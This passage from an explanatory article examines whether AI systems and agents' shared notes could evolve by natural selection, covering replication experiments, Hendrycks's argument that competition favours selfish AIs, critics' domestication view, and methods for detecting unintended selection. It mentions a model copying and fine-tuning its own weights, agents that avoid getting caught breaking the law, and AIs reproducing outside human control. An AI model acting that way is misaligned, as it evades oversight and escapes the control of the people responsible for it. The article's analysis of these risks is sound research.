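Hintze also tried to reproduce a real language model, with 0.6 billion weights, by training a new model on its output. The new model learned to write the copying program almost perfectly. But after two billion tokens of training, which took about two days on a specialized processor, its advantage over guessing on standard tests was only about a third of the original's. Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on course to evolve this way for now.

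One route that would take less compute remains untested. A model could copy its weights and then fine-tune the copy on a collection of text that it also passes on and alters. Copying the weights would take little compute, and the changes to the text would provide inherited variation.

These experiments show that language models can meet the conditions for selection, but not that those conditions would arise without someone planning them. Hintze built the system to evolve, and a large language model wrote the first ancestors.

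### Who does the selecting

People who argue that AI will evolve whether or not anyone plans it usually mean whole AI systems competing in the world. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that companies will create variation by adapting AIs to different needs. He expects new AIs to resemble old ones because developers copy models, imitate rivals and reuse training data. He also expects useful AIs to spread, along with AIs that only appear useful.

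Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law". If the first agent earns more, competition may push other companies to adopt agents like it.

Critics accept that selection can act on software but doubt that it would favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, compare AI development to domestication. People with foresight choose which systems to copy and may choose obedient ones, as breeders did with farm animals. The more such choices direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild, even in a competitive market. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human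 control. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, among machines as well as living things.

The disagreement is therefore about who controls copying. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under complete, centralized human control.

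A breeder can still get unintended results. The people who chose GenProg's repairs and Sims's creatures had full control over reproduction, but their scores did not capture what they wanted. Choosing which agents to run also gives a company little control over which notes those agents copy, so their shared memory might work more like an ecosystem even if the company breeds the agents carefully.

### How to test for unintended selection

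A lineage record is the best starting point. It would list when each note was written, which agent wrote it, and which earlier notes that agent worked from. It has to include deleted notes, because we can't tell from the surviving notes alone what they outcompeted. Cuadros and colleagues keep a similar record of versions. In one entry, a reviewer rejected a faulty version before a revised one passed.

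Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced copying in more detail by attaching a unique tag to each of about eight million characters. A copied character kept its tag. In a run without a takeover, the number of different tags gradually fell to about three million and stayed there. When a replicator took over, the number dropped suddenly and a few tags became very common. Since some tags disappeared even without a takeover, only the sudden drop indicated one.

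With such a record, researchers can measure a trait in every unit, count the copies each unit leaves, and calculate the covariance between the two. In the useless-note example, notes with the advice make up 1 per cent of the store and leave about 1.5 copies each, compared with an average of one. The covariance is about 0.01 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.005, which is the half-percentage-point rise in the first week. Researchers should also check that copies keep the trait.

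A single week is too short a test. If the number of copies per note varied at random around an average of one, ten notes with no advantage would leave 15 or more copies about 8 per cent of the time. After four weeks, the advice would be in about 49 notes, which would very rarely happen by chance.

Even a reliable covariance doesn't show that the trait caused the copying, because the notes with the advice might also be shorter or more recent. An experiment can separate these explanations. Soubki and colleagues describe one from 1982, in which the biologist Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds and trimmed the tails of others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Researchers could take matching notes, add the advice to half of them at random, and add a neutral sentence of the same length to the rest.

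They could also break the link between a trait and how often it is copied, as Guttenberg and Rosa did when they copied networks regardless of attention. For example, they could make agents carry over randomly chosen notes. If the advice then stopped spreading, selection probably explains why it spread before. If it kept spreading, agents might be writing it afresh each time, because the same model tends to produce the same phrases.

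That last possibility makes language models harder to study than Tierra's creatures or tagged characters. An agent may read five notes and write a sixth that repeats none of them word for word. A record of what the agent read identifies the possible parents but not how much each contributed. Researchers could estimate each note's contribution by removing one note at a time and having the agent write the sixth again. They would need to repeat this several times for each set of notes because the agent's wording varies.
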